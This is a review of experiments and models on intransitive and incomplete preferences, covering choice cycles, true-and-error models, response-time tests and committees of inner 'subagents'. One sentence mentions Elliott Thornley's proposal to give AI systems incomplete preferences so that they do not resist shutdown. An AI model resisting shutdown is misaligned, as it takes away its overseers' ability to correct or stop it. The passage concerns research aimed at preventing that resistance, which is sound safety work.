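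Six of Tversky's eight students broke at least one inequality, but only one did so significantly. That student chose a over d 60% of the time, d over e every time, and e over a 75% of the time, for a sum of 2.35. Another student's violation was right at the usual 5% significance threshold. Since Tversky had picked these eight out of 18 for their tendency to cycle, Regenwetter and colleagues think the one clear violation may be due to chance. They also checked 107 data sets from other studies that pooled many people's choices. Twelve broke the inequalities, four of them significantly, which is about what chance would produce.

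They then repeated Tversky's experiment with 18 students and no screening. Each student saw three sets of five gambles and chose 20 times between each pair within a set. One set updated Tversky's prizes for inflation, one had gambles of equal average value, and one paid in things like coffee and film rentals. Of the 54 data sets, only two broke the inequalities significantly, and both came from the same student. In simulations, the test detected about 77% of randomly chosen violations, so a weak test doesn't explain why so few appeared. Some of the clearest violations they found in earlier work came from a study of 12 grey jays, four of which broke the inequalities.

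These results count against majority voting as an account of how people choose gambles, because a steady cycle gives rates that sum to 3. They are consistent with taking turns, but they don't favour it over a single ranking with errors. Someone who always ranks the gambles A, B, C and errs 10% of the time on every pair has rates of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1, which sum to 1.9 and also satisfy the inequality. Birnbaum (2011), in *Testing Mixture Models of Transitive Preference*, interpreted the same 18 students' choices as mostly one transitive ranking plus error.

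### Two tests that disagree

Jim's adviser violates weak stochastic transitivity but satisfies the triangle inequality. Bob's adviser chooses A over B, B over C and A over C more than half the time each, which satisfies weak stochastic transitivity. But his choice rates violate the triangle inequality, so no mixture of rankings can produce them.

Birnbaum (2021), in *Testing Transitivity of Preference in Individuals*, points out that one ranking with errors can produce these choice rates. Suppose somebody always prefers A to B to C, but chooses wrongly 10% of the time between A and B, 10% between B and C, and 30% between A and C. They will choose A over B with probability 0.9, B over C with probability 0.9, and C over A with probability 0.3. So Bob's adviser may have completely stable preferences but often get one comparison wrong. Violating the triangle inequality doesn't prove that preferences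 are intransitive, and neither does violating weak stochastic transitivity.

The errors have to be unusual, though. In the logistic noise model, mistakes are rarest between the options furthest apart in value, so if he takes A over B 90% of the time and B over C 90% of the time, he should take A over C about 99% of the time. For that last rate to be 70%, something must make A and C hard to compare even though A is clearly better. This could happen if B shares some features with each of them while A and C share none.

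Economists have recently studied this possibility under the name of complexity. *Is Complexity the Problem?* (Si, 2026) compares it with the other obvious explanation, a mixture of different preferences. Each explains patterns that the other can't. A single person who finds A and C hard to compare can choose A over B 90% of the time and B over C 90% of the time, but A over C only 60% of the time. No mixture of people produces these rates if each person chooses by a single scale of value and makes mistakes that depend only on how far apart the options are on that scale. A mixture does easily produce the rates of Jim's adviser, which a single ranking can't produce even when the options are hard to compare.

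Si applied this to an experiment on snacks. Participants chose KitKat over M&M's 84% of the time, M&M's over fruit snacks 58%, and KitKat over fruit snacks 61%, though a single scale of value would require the last figure to be above 84%. These rates could mean that chocolate and fruit are hard to compare, or that people have firm but different tastes, with 58% ranking the snacks KitKat, M&M's, fruit and most of the rest putting fruit first. In this experiment and another on judging images, differences between people explained the choices better than difficulty of comparison did, even though the model with only such differences allows fewer patterns of choice.

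The same arithmetic applies if we replace the people in the crowd with parts of one person. But Si's data aren't evidence for such parts, because they pool the choices of many people, who obviously differ. The result does show that a mixture of clear preferences can easily look like one confused chooser.

### Telling errors from real changes

Birnbaum's main objection to Regenwetter and colleagues is that choice rates can't show whether someone's preferences are transitive, however carefully the rates are tested. Suppose two people each choose from the pairs AB, BC and CA 100 times. The first follows the ranking A, B, C on 33 occasions, C, A, B on 33 and B, C, A on 34. The second chooses in a cycle every time, taking A over B, B over C and C over A on 66 occasions and the reverse on 34. Both take A over B 66% of the time, and their other rates differ by no more than a percentage point. A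 test that uses only the rates can't distinguish them, although the first person is always transitive and the second never is. Tversky's data survive only in a form that hides this difference, so nobody can tell which of the two his students resembled.

Birnbaum's alternative is to look at which choices occur together. The true-and-error model assumes that a person's real preferences stay the same within a short session but may change from one session to the next. The experimenter presents each pair twice per session, with other questions in between. If the answers differ within a session, the model counts that as error. Let p be the share of sessions in which the person really prefers X to Y, and e the chance of a mistake on any one choice. Then:

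- P(X both times) = p(1 − e)² + (1 − p)e²
- P(X once, Y once) = 2e(1 − e)
- P(Y both times) = pe² + (1 − p)(1 − e)²

In the first line, a person can choose X twice either by preferring it and making no mistakes or by preferring Y and making two. The method works because the second line doesn't contain p. However often the person's real preferences change between sessions, the rate of reversals within a session depends only on e. If e is 0.1, the person reverses their choice 2 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 18% of the time. An experimenter who sees 18% reversals can therefore infer an error rate of 10%, and then work out p from the other two lines.

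Suppose one part of a person prefers X and is in charge in 75% of sessions, another part prefers Y and is in charge in the rest, and both make mistakes 10% of the time. The person then chooses X 70% of the time. So would someone who draws a new ranking for every choice, with a 70% chance that it favors X, and never errs, and so would someone who has a single ranking that puts X first and errs 30% of the time.

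| Process behind a 70% rate for X | X both times | One of each | Y both times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turns that last a whole session, with 10% errors | 61% | 18% | 21% |
| A new ranking for every choice, no errors | 49% | 42% | 9% |
| One ranking, with 30% errors | 49% | 42% | 9% |

The last two rows are identical because in both cases each choice is independent of the one before, so knowing that the person chose X the first time doesn't help us predict the second choice. In the first row it helps a good deal, since it suggests that the part that prefers X is in charge today. Alternation therefore predicts dependent responses, provided that turns last longer than a single choice. If a new part takes over every few seconds, we can't distinguish the model from plain error using choices between a single pair of options, so a theory of parts that take turns has to specify how long a turn lasts.

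Three pairs allow eight possible patterns of true preference, of which six are transitive rankings and two are cycles. A session that presents each pair twice can produce 64 patterns of answers. Birnbaum uses the frequencies of these answer patterns to estimate how often each true pattern occurs, and preferences are transitive if the two cycles have a probability of zero. The method assumes that true preferences don't change within a session. In *Note on Birnbaum and Wan (2020)*, Birnbaum and Quan (2020) simulated data from 57 processes, including some that break the model's assumptions, and report that the test of transitivity still gave the right answer.

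Some allowance for error seems unavoidable. Suppose one gamble offers an even chance of $95 or $12, and another offers an even chance of $84 or $10. Every sensible ranking puts the first gamble on top, so every part should choose it, yet some people take the worse gamble in choices as plain as this. A mixture model without errors can't explain even one such choice. With the true-and-error model, researchers can check whether these mistakes are as common as the person's reversals would suggest.

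### Were the choices in 2011 independent?

Regenwetter and colleagues used a statistical test that assumes a person's choices are independent and that the rate of each choice stays constant throughout the experiment. They put unrelated gambles between the important ones to make these assumptions hold, but did not check whether this worked.

For the set of gambles modelled on Tversky's, Birnbaum compared all 190 pairs of the 20 repetitions for each student. If the choices were independent and the rates constant, agreement between two repetitions should not depend on how far apart they were. For 15 of the 18 students, agreement fell as the distance grew. If a rise and a fall were equally likely for each student, at least 15 falls would happen about four times in a thousand. Birnbaum (2012) then developed the idea into a formal test in *A statistical test of independence in choice data with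 small samples*.

Cha, Choi and colleagues (2013), in *Reply*, answered with an older test that counts how often someone's choice changes from one presentation of a pair to the next. They ran it 540 times on the 2011 data, and it rejected independence in about 3% of cases, fewer than the 5% expected by chance. They also objected that the false-alarm rate of Birnbaum's tests was unknown, and that the results, which came from a third of the data, did not recur for the same students in the other two-thirds. Birnbaum (2013), in *True-and-error models violate independence and yet they are testable*, disputed all of this.

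The older test is probably not sensitive enough to detect this kind of change. It takes one pair of gambles at a time and compares only neighbouring presentations, so it could easily miss a slow drift that appears faintly in all ten pairs. The failure to replicate is a more serious problem for the idea of several rankings taking turns, because if a cautious part had taken over halfway through, the student should have become more cautious with every set of gambles, not just one. This experiment alone doesn't settle the question. It also gave change little chance to appear, because each student made all 800 or so choices in a single session.

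Experiments that give people more time have found more change. In *Testing transitivity of preferences using linked designs*, Birnbaum and Bahra (2012) tested 136 people, some in two sessions a week apart, and put many other questions between blocks of related choices. Very few people had intransitive preferences, but most violated independence and constancy. In an earlier experiment by the same researchers, a few people followed one ranking perfectly for at least two blocks of 20 choices and later followed the opposite ranking perfectly for at least two more. Neither random error nor drawing a new ranking for every choice would produce this pattern. In Birnbaum's later study of 22 people over 30 sessions, most also showed signs of real change.

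Looking at whole patterns can also uncover possible cycles. One of the 18 students in 2011 chose the larger prize in three neighbouring pairs 80%, 85% and 90% of the time, but chose the better chance of winning in the pair furthest apart 80% of the time. This is Tversky's cycle with four gambles instead of five, and the student made all four choices in it in 12 of the 20 repetitions. If choices were independent and rankings transitive, the chance of this would be at most 32% per repetition. Birnbaum still hesitates to call the cycle real, because there are five ways to pick four gambles out of five, which makes it more likely that one of them shows a cycle by chance.

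### Why cycles are rare anyway

Birnbaum lists Cavagnaro and Davis-Stober (2014) among several reviews that found the published violations of transitivity unimpressive and possibly due to error. These findings don't imply that people have one transitive ranking and sometimes make mistakes, because people who choose in much more disorderly ways would also rarely cycle, as Rubinstein and Segal (2012) show in *On the likelihood of cyclic comparisons*.

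In one of the cases they study, a person draws a new ranking for each comparison. Cycles are then most likely with the mixture Jim's adviser uses, which has three rankings in equal shares. If Jim offers her the three pairs on three unrelated days, the chance of a cycle is (2/3)³ = 8/27 in one direction and (1/3)³ = 1/27 in the other, or 1/3 in total. This is only slightly higher than the 1/4 chance from tossing a coin for each pair. If she uses the same ranking for all three comparisons, her choices never form a cycle.

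Rubinstein and Segal's main case is a person with no ranking. To compare two gambles, this person imagines playing each once and picks the one that came out better. Suppose the first gamble pays 2 for certain, the second pays 4 with a chance of 1/3 and otherwise 1, and the third pays 3 with a chance of 2/3 and otherwise 0. The first usually beats the second, the second usually beats the third, and the third usually beats the first. But the person's three choices form a cycle only 8/27 of the time, and Rubinstein and Segal prove that no other three gambles give a higher figure. Someone with no stable preferences would therefore look transitive more than 70% of the time. With a long list of similar gambles, a cycle somewhere becomes almost certain, so longer lists are better tests.

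The shortage of cycles is therefore weak evidence for a single ranking, at least when an experimenter asks about only three options once each. The repeated choices are more informative, and suggest that many people hold one transitive ranking for a while and then another, as we would expect if parts of the mind took long turns choosing.

### Changing your mind without having parts

In the best-known illustration of the mixture model, Jim's adviser also alternates between transitive rankings, but she is a single agent with a constant goal. She always wants a short walk, and her timetable determines which place gives her one.

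Birnbaum gives a second way to get several rankings from one agent. In a common formula for the value of a gamble, one number controls how strongly the person responds to differences in the chance of winning. When that number is 0.7, the formula ranks the updated version of Tversky's gambles from the best chance of winning to the largest prize. At 0.6 some of the gambles have changed places, at 0.5 the order is mostly reversed, and at 0.4 it is fully reversed. If the number drifts from 0.7 to 0.4 during an experiment because the person is getting bored or bolder, the experimenter will see one ranking at the start and its reverse at the end, even though only one taste has gradually changed.

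A record of the order in which the rankings appeared would help a little. If a person's taste drifts, it should pass through the rankings in between. If parts take turns, the person should jump straight from one ranking to another and later return to exactly the same ones. But moods can also change abruptly and recur, so a person who jumps between two rankings may just be cheerful on some days and gloomy on others.

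If a cautious part and a bold part share one person, they can disagree about the same choice. The cautious part has a view about Friday's gamble as well as Monday's, and while it is in charge it might pay to stop the bold part from making Friday's choice. A change of mood or taste involves no such conflict. Someone who fancies soup today and salad tomorrow has no reason today to forbid tomorrow's salad. To look for this conflict, an experimenter would have to let people pay to fix their later choices in advance, and see whether they do so more often when they expect to be in the other state by then. In the gambling experiments each choice stood on its own, so the participants never had the chance.

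## Majority voting inside one person: cycles in choices of partners and lotteries

Parts that vote can make a person inconsistent in the same way every time, whereas parts that take turns make her inconsistent from one occasion to the next. The French mathematician Condorcet pointed out in 1785 that most voters can prefer A to B, most B to C, and most C to A, even if every voter has a transitive ranking. This is possible because each majority is a different set of people. Ambition, Comfort and Curiosity gave the woman with three job offers cyclic preferences in the same way.

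Neither the noise model nor a mixture model allows a stable cycle like hers. Her three choice rates sum to 3, but the triangle inequality allows at most 2. If she errs on 10% of choices, the sum is still 2.7, and she would have to err on a third of them for it to fall to 2. So inner majorities should be easy to detect, provided the experimenter finds options on which the parts disagree in a way that produces a cycle.

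### Three marriage partners

Kenneth May tried this in *Intransitivity, Utility, and the Aggregation of Preference Patterns* (1954), which described three possible marriage partners to 62 college students. Partner A was very intelligent, plain and well off, B was intelligent, very good-looking and poor, and C was fairly intelligent, good-looking and rich. Ranking them by intelligence gives A, B, C, by looks B, C, A, and by wealth C, A, B. Ambition, Comfort and Curiosity ranked the three jobs in the same pattern, so a student who gave each quality one vote would choose in a cycle.

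The students preferred A to B by 39 to 23, B to C by 57 to 5, and C to A by 33 to 29. Seventeen students made all three of these choices, and none showed the opposite cycle.

Some of May's 62 students must have chosen intransitively. A transitive student can agree with at most two of the three majority choices, so 62 transitive students could supply at most 124 votes, but the three majorities add up to 129. *Identifying Nontransitive Preferences* (Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Garagnani, 2024) nevertheless describes May's evidence as a cycle only in the students' combined choices, a kind of cycle that can arise even when every individual is transitive.

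The evidence is still weak, because the choices were hypothetical and each student answered each question only once. If the students had answered every question independently at the group's rates, about 31% of them (0.63 × 0.92 × 0.53), or 19 students, would be expected to produce this cycle by chance. The 17 students who did so in May's study may therefore have been undecided rather than cyclical, and might have answered differently the next day. The other 45 students chose transitively, which they wouldn't have done if everyone gave intelligence, looks and wealth one vote each.

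### Three lotteries that beat each other

Lotteries are easier to repeat and to pay out. Butler and Pogrebna (2018), in *Predictably intransitive preferences*, designed sets of three that a majority vote would put in a cycle. In the most important set, each lottery has three equally likely prizes, in pounds:

- X = (15, 15, 3)
- Y = (10, 10, 10)
- Z = (27, 5, 5)

Suppose someone always picks the lottery more likely to pay the larger prize. X beats Y whenever X pays 15, and Y beats Z whenever Z pays 5, each with a probability of 2/3. Z beats X if Z pays 27, or if Z pays 5 and X pays 3, so its probability of winning is 1/3 + (2/3 × 1/3) = 5/9. This person therefore chooses X over Y, Y over Z and Z over X.

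If the lotteries are independent, there are 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 equally likely combinations of prizes. We can treat the choice as a vote among 27 parts, each of which expects a different combination and ranks the lotteries accordingly. Every part's ranking is transitive, but X beats Y by 18 votes to 9, Y beats Z by 18 to 9, and Z beats X by 15 to 12. Choosing like this is sometimes the right policy, for example for a broker who gets a bonus only if her portfolio does better than a rival's.

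Butler and Pogrebna gave 100 students at the University of Warwick 11 sets of three lotteries. Each student chose between the lotteries in every pair twice, with other tasks in between, and played out one randomly selected choice for money. The control set, of a kind that earlier experiments had used, produced cycles 6% of the time, compared with 26.5% for the other ten sets and 59% for X, Y and Z.

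That last figure is too high for either rival explanation. Butler and Pogrebna put the limit for one ranking with random errors at 25%, and a person who draws a new ranking for every comparison would cycle at most a third of the time. Carelessness doesn't explain it either, because the half of the students who changed their answers least between rounds averaged more cycles than the other half, 6.2 out of a possible 20 compared with 4.6.

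Butler and Pogrebna also asked the students to rank all three lotteries at once. Students chose the certain £10 over Z 35.5% of the time but ranked it first of the three 48.5% of the time. No fixed mixture of rankings can produce these percentages, because any ranking that puts the £10 first also puts it above Z.

### The wrong cycle

Most of the cycles ran opposite to the one that majority voting predicts. In the first round, 59 of the 100 students chose Y over X, Z over Y and X over Z, and none made the predicted choices. In the second round, 18 students made the predicted choices, but eight of them had chosen in the opposite cycle in the first round.

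*Reanalysis of Butler and Pogrebna (2018) using true and error model* (Birnbaum, 2020) used people's reversals between rounds to estimate how many of the cycles reflected true preferences rather than errors. Averaged over the 11 sets, about 11% of true preferences formed the cycle that Butler and Pogrebna's majority rule predicts for X, Y and Z, and about 18% formed the opposite one.

Even the 11% is doubtful. It includes an estimate of 37% for X, Y and Z, but that estimate's margin of error runs from 0 to 52%, and nobody's choices formed that cycle in both rounds. The cycle was statistically significant in only two sets, and majority voting predicts no cycle in one of them.

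Birnbaum points out that the opposite cycles fit regret theory better. In regret theory, a person compares what each option would have paid and gives large differences disproportionate weight. For example, suppose X pays £5 more than Y in two outcomes, but £7 less in a third, when it pays only £3. Regret over missing out on the £7 can outweigh the two £5 gains.

Regret theory doesn't divide a person into parts, but a committee could behave the same way if its members had more influence when they had more at stake. The formula Birnbaum uses to compare these theories raises each difference in value to a power. As the power approaches zero, every difference counts equally, which is a majority vote. A power of one gives a weighted sum, which never cycles. A power above one can produce the cycle that regret theory predicts.

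So the reverse cycles are evidence against giving each part one vote, but not against committees in general. But when one draw determines all the prizes, a modeller who can choose both the power and a second number for how quickly extra money loses its appeal can fit six of the eight possible patterns of choice among X, Y and Z. Most of what people might do would therefore count as a success, as it did for the models with no limit on the number of selves.

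### One majority voter in 22

A group average of 11% could mean that everyone uses majority voting occasionally or that a few people use it all the time. To find out which, Birnbaum gave 22 students the four sets of lotteries that had produced the most cycles. Each student faced every choice 60 times, twice in each of 30 sessions.

This time, the colour of a single marble determined the prize for every lottery, and the students saw the prizes set out by colour. This made majority voting much easier, because one could simply count the colours that favoured each lottery:

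| Marble | X pays | Y pays | Z pays | Ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 15 | 10 | 27 | Z, X, Y |
| White | 15 | 10 | 5 | X, Y, Z |
| Blue | 3 | 10 | 5 | Y, Z, X |

Even so, the most common pattern was transitive for 20 of the 22 students, usually a preference for the safer lottery. Seven showed significant evidence of intransitive preferences at least some of the time, and 14 changed their true preferences during the study. Only one student fitted the majority rule throughout, with an estimated 95% of true preferences in the predicted cycle.

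Two others followed the rule some of the time. For two of the sets, one student followed the majority cycle on 110 of 120 occasions, but for the other two, the same student chose the lottery with the higher average prize on 113 of 120 occasions. The other student mostly preferred safe lotteries for about 20 sessions, then always followed the majority cycle in the last eight. The second student's choice rates over all 30 sessions sum to less than 2 for every set, so a test of the triangle inequality would not have detected the cycles.

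It is hard to describe this last student as having parts that disagree. The prizes determine how the lotteries rank on each colour, and they never changed, so the rule for combining these rankings must have changed. The student seems to have started counting colours as a quick way to get through a long, repetitive task.

The earlier results were also fragile. The model had estimated that the regret cycle for X, Y and Z made up 51% of true preferences in Butler and Pogrebna's data, but here the estimate was 2%. When 220 other students later made the same choices, cycles of both kinds made up about 3% of true preferences across the four sets. Inner majority voting may exist, but most people don't choose between lotteries that way.

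### Using speed to find preferences

Alós-Ferrer and colleagues look for cycles in a different way, by timing people's choices. Easy choices tend to be both faster and more accurate than hard ones, so mistakes tend to be slow. If cycles were just mistakes, at least some of the choices in them should be slow too. The method has four steps:

1. A person chooses between the same two options, A and B, many times, and the experimenter records how long each choice takes.
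2. For every possible deadline, such as one second or two seconds, the experimenter counts how often the person had chosen A by then and how often B.
3. If A is ahead at every deadline, the method concludes that the person prefers A. If the lead changes hands, it reaches no conclusion.
4. If it reaches a conclusion for every pair in a loop of options, and the preferences go round in a circle, the person has a genuine cycle.

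The third step follows from a model in which the person feels some strength of preference on each trial, positive for A and negative for B. Noise makes this strength vary, but its average is the true preference. Stronger feelings produce faster answers, so each deadline corresponds to some strength s. If A leads at every deadline, feelings stronger than s in favour of A are at least as common as equally strong ones in favour of B, whatever s is. The average strength is

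∫₀^∞ [P(strength > s) − P(strength < −s)] ds

If the bracket is never negative, neither is the average, so the person must prefer A or be indifferent. This holds for any noise that averages zero.

One participant chose among gambles offering a 41% chance of $400, a 38% chance of $425 and a 35% chance of $450. They chose the $400 gamble over the $425 one 65% of the time, $425 over $450 90% of the time, and $450 over $400 60% of the time. In all three pairs, they chose the same gamble more often at every deadline, so this counts as a genuine cycle under the method. Another participant's choices also formed a cycle, but it doesn't count because in one pair the gamble they chose more often changed between deadlines.

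Alós-Ferrer and colleagues applied the method to two existing experiments, one by Davis-Stober and colleagues, in which 60 people each made 960 choices, and one by Kalenscher and colleagues, in which 30 people each made 200. The method reached a conclusion for every pair in 21% of the loops in the Davis-Stober data and 54% of those in the Kalenscher data. On average, 19.24% and 13.83% of these fully decided loops were genuine cycles, which is only about 4% and 6% of all loops. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues regard their results as a lower bound, since some of the undecided loops may be cycles too.

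### If different parts answer on different trials

Alós-Ferrer and colleagues claim that no transitive model can explain these cycles, not even one in which people draw a ranking at random from many. If they are right, the cycles can't be explained by parts taking turns. Whether the claim holds depends on how long the parts take to answer.

Suppose Ambition, Comfort and Curiosity take turns choosing, and each gives its favourite job 2 points, the next 1 and the last 0. Each part answers faster when the difference in points is larger. Between A and C, Comfort and Curiosity both pick C slowly, because each gives it only one more point than A. Ambition picks A quickly, because it gives A two more points than C. A is therefore ahead at short deadlines and C at long ones, and the method correctly gives no conclusion.

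The claim holds here, as it does whenever strength of preference is a difference in points. Averaging the parts' points is a weighted sum, so it gives each job a single score, and ranking jobs by a single score can't produce a cycle.

Suppose instead that each part knows its ranking and takes equally long over every pair. When the choice is between C and A, C gets two-thirds of the answers overall and has twice as many as A at every deadline. The same is true of A against B and of B against C. By this method, the cycle counts as genuine, although every answer came from a transitive ranking. C stays ahead of A even if the parts differ in speed, as long as Ambition is never more than twice as likely as the other parts to have answered by a given deadline.

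This example violates the method's assumption that speed depends only on strength of preference, on the same scale in every trial. That assumption is reasonable for a single agent, but less reasonable if different parts answer on different trials, because one part might deliberate while another answers from habit.

Alós-Ferrer and colleagues concede that a plain mixture of three rankings also breaks another of their conditions, which requires the possible strengths to form a continuous range. They add noise to smooth out the mixture, but the smoothed version still ties speed to differences in utility. Their results are good evidence against one ranking with errors and against mixtures whose members all follow the same law of speed, but the results don't rule out taking turns in general.

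### Small trade-offs that don't add up

Even if the cycles are genuine, they don't look like the result of a vote. The most common cycles in both experiments came from people who repeatedly gave up a little money for a slightly better chance of winning, then accepted a much worse chance for a lot more money. The participant who chose among $400, $425 and $450 did this.

These gambles have only two features, the prize and the chance of winning it. A part that cared about the prize and a part that cared about the chance would disagree about every pair, so every vote would be a tie. A rule of picking whichever gamble is more likely to pay more doesn't explain the choices either. If the gambles are independent, the $425 gamble pays more than the $400 one 38% of the time and less 25% of the time, yet the participant usually chose the $400 gamble.

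A person could easily choose like this without any part of them disagreeing with another, if they compare the options one feature at a time. They need only the shortcut that Tversky's students used, with the prize and the chance swapped, so that they ignore a $25 difference in the prize but not a $50 one. Birnbaum reports that Ranyard and colleagues fitted a model of this type to the choices of 129 people from seven studies. The model fit about 85% of the people acceptably, and about 30% seemed to violate weak stochastic transitivity in the way it predicts.

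Birnbaum is not persuaded, and has a good counterexample. Suppose one gamble pays $95 if you win and $5 if you lose, and another pays $55 if you win and $20 if you lose. If the chance of winning is 95% for both, the $95 gamble looks better. If it is 10% for both, the $55 gamble looks better because it pays more if you lose. Someone who compares feature by feature can't make this switch, because the chance is the same for both gambles and the prizes haven't changed. But people do switch, including the few who chose in cycles in two large experiments by Birnbaum and colleagues.

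The same objection applies to a committee in which one part looks only at the winning prize and another only at the consolation prize, each with a fixed number of votes. Neither part would change its vote if the chance of winning changed. A more complicated committee could avoid this problem, and so could a person who sometimes judges each gamble as a whole and sometimes compares gambles feature by feature.

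People seem to move between these two ways of choosing, depending on how the options are displayed. *Within-alternative processing supports transitivity of preferences in multiattribute choice* (2026) reports three experiments, one of them a preregistered replication. Participants chose transitively much more often when the display helped them combine each option's features into an overall judgment than when it encouraged them to compare one feature at a time. Two simple shortcuts accounted for the violations of transitivity.

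This is what one would expect of a single agent who saves effort by comparing whatever is easiest to compare. It is harder to explain with a theory of voting parts, because rearranging a table doesn't change which marriage partner is richer or better-looking, so the parts should vote as they did before. A defender could reply that the layout determines which parts get to vote. That may be true, but the defender would then have to specify in advance which parts each layout excludes.

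## Options people cannot rank: deferral, the status quo and inner vetoes

People whose parts decide by voting can cycle through the same options, but if each part has a veto, they should stay with the option they already have. In the three-job example, the woman kept whichever job she had under the unanimity rule because her parts never all agreed on a swap.

### A committee that must agree on a pizza

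John Wentworth's *Why Subagents?* (2019), which proposes this model of the mind, opens with an example about pizza toppings. Someone prefers pepperoni or mushrooms to plain cheese, and likes a pizza with both toppings best. Between pepperoni alone and mushrooms alone, they prefer whichever they already have, so they refuse to swap. Their preferences never form a cycle, so nobody can take their money through a series of trades that leaves them where they started. But no single utility function describes these preferences. If one topping had higher utility, they would swap the other for it, and if the two were equal, they wouldn't mind swapping.

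Such preferences are easy to describe as those of a two-member committee. One member cares only about pepperoni, the other only about mushrooms, and every change needs the consent of both. Each pizza has two scores, one for each member: (0, 0) for plain cheese, (1, 0) for pepperoni, (0, 1) for mushrooms and (1, 1) for both. The committee accepts a change only if neither score falls. It will add mushrooms to a pepperoni pizza, but it won't replace the pepperoni with mushrooms.

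Wentworth argues that a committee like this can represent any preferences without cycles over a finite number of options. The smallest such committee has as many members as the preferences' order dimension, which is the number of separate scores needed to reproduce them. The order dimension is two for the pizza preferences and one for an ordinary ranking.

This number is not a count of the parts a person really has. The woman with three jobs had three parts, but two would have blocked the same swaps if one ranked the jobs A, B, C and the other C, B, A. Two opposite rankings would be enough even if she refused every swap among twenty jobs. The committee model also has the weakness of other models with no limit on the number of selves, since the only pattern it rules out is a cycle.

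Economists reached a similar structure much earlier. Robert Aumann dropped completeness from the axioms of expected utility in 1962, and Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok developed the approach in 2004. Nielsen and Rigotti (2022), in *Revealed Incomplete Preferences*, give the resulting rule for two gambles p and q:

p ≽ q if and only if E[u(p)] ≥ E[u(q)] for every u in U

A multi-utility representation describes a person's preferences with a set of utility functions, U. For each function u in U, E[u(p)] is the average utility of gamble p. The person ranks p at least as high as q only if E[u(p)] is at least as high as E[u(q)] for every u in U. We can think of each function as a part of the person with its own attitude to risk, although the mathematics doesn't require this.

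Two gambles in Nielsen and Rigotti's experiment depend on whether an event happens. The wide gamble pays $14, or $2 if the event happens. The narrow gamble pays $9, or $11 if it happens. If the event has a one in three chance of happening, a bold part that goes by average winnings values the wide gamble at $10.00 and the narrow one at $9.67. A cautious part with logarithmic utility values the wide gamble at only a guaranteed $7.32 and the narrow one at a guaranteed $9.62. The parts disagree, so the person can't rank the gambles.

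### An extra ten cents

The veto model predicts that this person will keep whichever gamble they already have, which psychologists call status quo bias. If they have neither and can wait, they will put off choosing. A small improvement to one of the gambles won't change either behavior.

Suppose they hold the wide gamble, and somebody offers them the narrow one with ten cents added to both prizes. Its average rises to $9.77, still less than the wide gamble's $10.00, so the bold part objects. That part won't accept the trade until the bonus reaches about 34 cents. If they hold the narrow gamble instead, the cautious part needs a bonus of about $1.64 to accept the wide one.

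An indifferent person would switch for one cent, because adding a cent to one of two equally good gambles makes it better. A small rise in salary likewise showed whether the woman with a job offer abroad was indifferent or unable to rank her options. The size of the bonus needed also measures how far the most reluctant part is from agreeing.

Wentworth extends the model to preferences that depend on a person's history, such as preferring New York to Boston after coming from Washington, but Boston to New York after coming from Philadelphia. Wentworth hypothesises that a committee approximates human behaviour in most situations, and imagines testing this by scanning a complete brain and looking for several separate optimisers, but the essay reports no data on people. One commenter on the essay suggests that the parts needn't literally be unanimous, because a decision can be blocked if some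 of them are strong enough. That is more plausible, but harder to test, since we would have to know beforehand which parts are strong enough.

### Would the parts make a deal?

Wentworth later rejected the essay's claim that nothing is wrong with incomplete preferences. Wentworth and Lorell (2023), in *Why Not Subagents?*, imagine that the two of them, John and David, share a pizza and that either can veto a change of topping. They value three of the toppings as follows:

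| Topping | John | David |
|---|---|---|
| Mushroom | 2 | 1 |
| Pepperoni | 3 | 2 |
| Anchovy | 1 | 3 |

John and David both prefer pepperoni to mushroom. But John vetoes any offer to swap mushroom for anchovy, and David vetoes any offer to swap anchovy for pepperoni. They would do better to sign a contract in which John allows the first swap and David allows the second, so that they can get from mushroom to pepperoni.

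The contract is fair only if the two swaps happen equally often. Suppose that, over many pizzas, John's promise would allow 10 swaps and David's would allow 20. They can toss a coin to decide whether David's promise applies, which lowers his average to 10 swaps. On average, 10 mushroom pizzas become pepperoni pizzas, and the number of anchovy pizzas stays the same. Each of them loses one point on each of his own 10 swaps and gains two on each of the other's, so both end up 10 points better off. When both promises apply, the pair has a complete ranking of the toppings.

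Wentworth and Lorell argue that a deal like this is available whenever someone prefers B to A but can't rank C against either. Someone who can't rank A against C, and still can't after A is slightly improved to B, is in this position. So if the parts of a mind can make binding deals, people should tend to lose this insensitivity to small improvements, which distinguishes them from people who are indifferent.

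The argument is informal, and Wentworth and Lorell list several ways it could fail. For example, John and David might disagree about which offers are likely to come up, in which case there may be no contract that both want to sign. They are also short-sighted in the example when they trade pizzas but far-sighted when they negotiate.

Elliott Thornley, a philosopher who has proposed giving AI systems incomplete preferences so that they don't resist shutdown, objects that the veto rule causes the loss, not the incomplete preferences. Someone who can't rank anchovy against mushroom or pepperoni can accept both swaps, and so get from mushroom to pepperoni without a contract. They only have to avoid ending up with something worse than an option they have already turned down. This seems right, but it creates a problem for the committee as a theory of psychology, because without the veto, incomplete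 preferences no longer imply that people will keep what they have. Like the original essay, this exchange was about what agents could or should do, and neither side offered data on people.

### Experiments that let people decline to choose

Nielsen and Rigotti asked 639 people online to compare gambles whose prizes depended on whether a dictionary's word of the day three days later would be a verb. Each person twice compared both the wide and the narrow gamble with every gamble in a set of 25 that included those two. In one round they had to pick a gamble from each pair. In the other, the free round, they could also say that they ranked the two exactly the same or that they didn't know how they ranked them. To encourage honest answers in the free round, the researchers used them to predict which of two new gambles each person would prefer, and paid out that gamble. They left "don't know"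 answers out of the calculation.

In this main sample, 39% of people said "don't know" at least once, but they said it in only about 3% of all comparisons, and those who ever used the answer gave it about 7% of the time. People seemed to understand the difference between not knowing and ranking two options the same. When they compared a gamble with itself, 93% said they ranked the two the same and fewer than 1% said they didn't know.

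Luce and Raiffa suggested in 1957 that people often choose intransitively when forced to choose between things they can't compare. Nielsen and Rigotti's results partly support this. When people had to choose, 4.0% of choices violated transitivity, compared with 1.7% when they were free not to, or 3.3% counting violations that involve a tie. But only 29% of the violations under forced choice involved a pair the person had called equal or unrankable, compared with 22% of the transitive choices. Most of the violations therefore came from gambles people thought they could rank.

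People also reversed 14% of their clear preferences when they had to choose again. Nielsen and Rigotti suggest that these reversals reveal gaps that people don't know they have in their preferences, which would mean that 98% of the sample had incomplete preferences. As support, they found that people tended to reverse themselves on the same questions that others answered with "don't know", with correlations of 0.83 and 0.80 for the two fixed gambles. However, a noise model would also predict more reversals on harder questions, and Nielsen and Rigotti concede that they can't tell the two explanations apart, so the 98% is much weaker evidence than the 39%.

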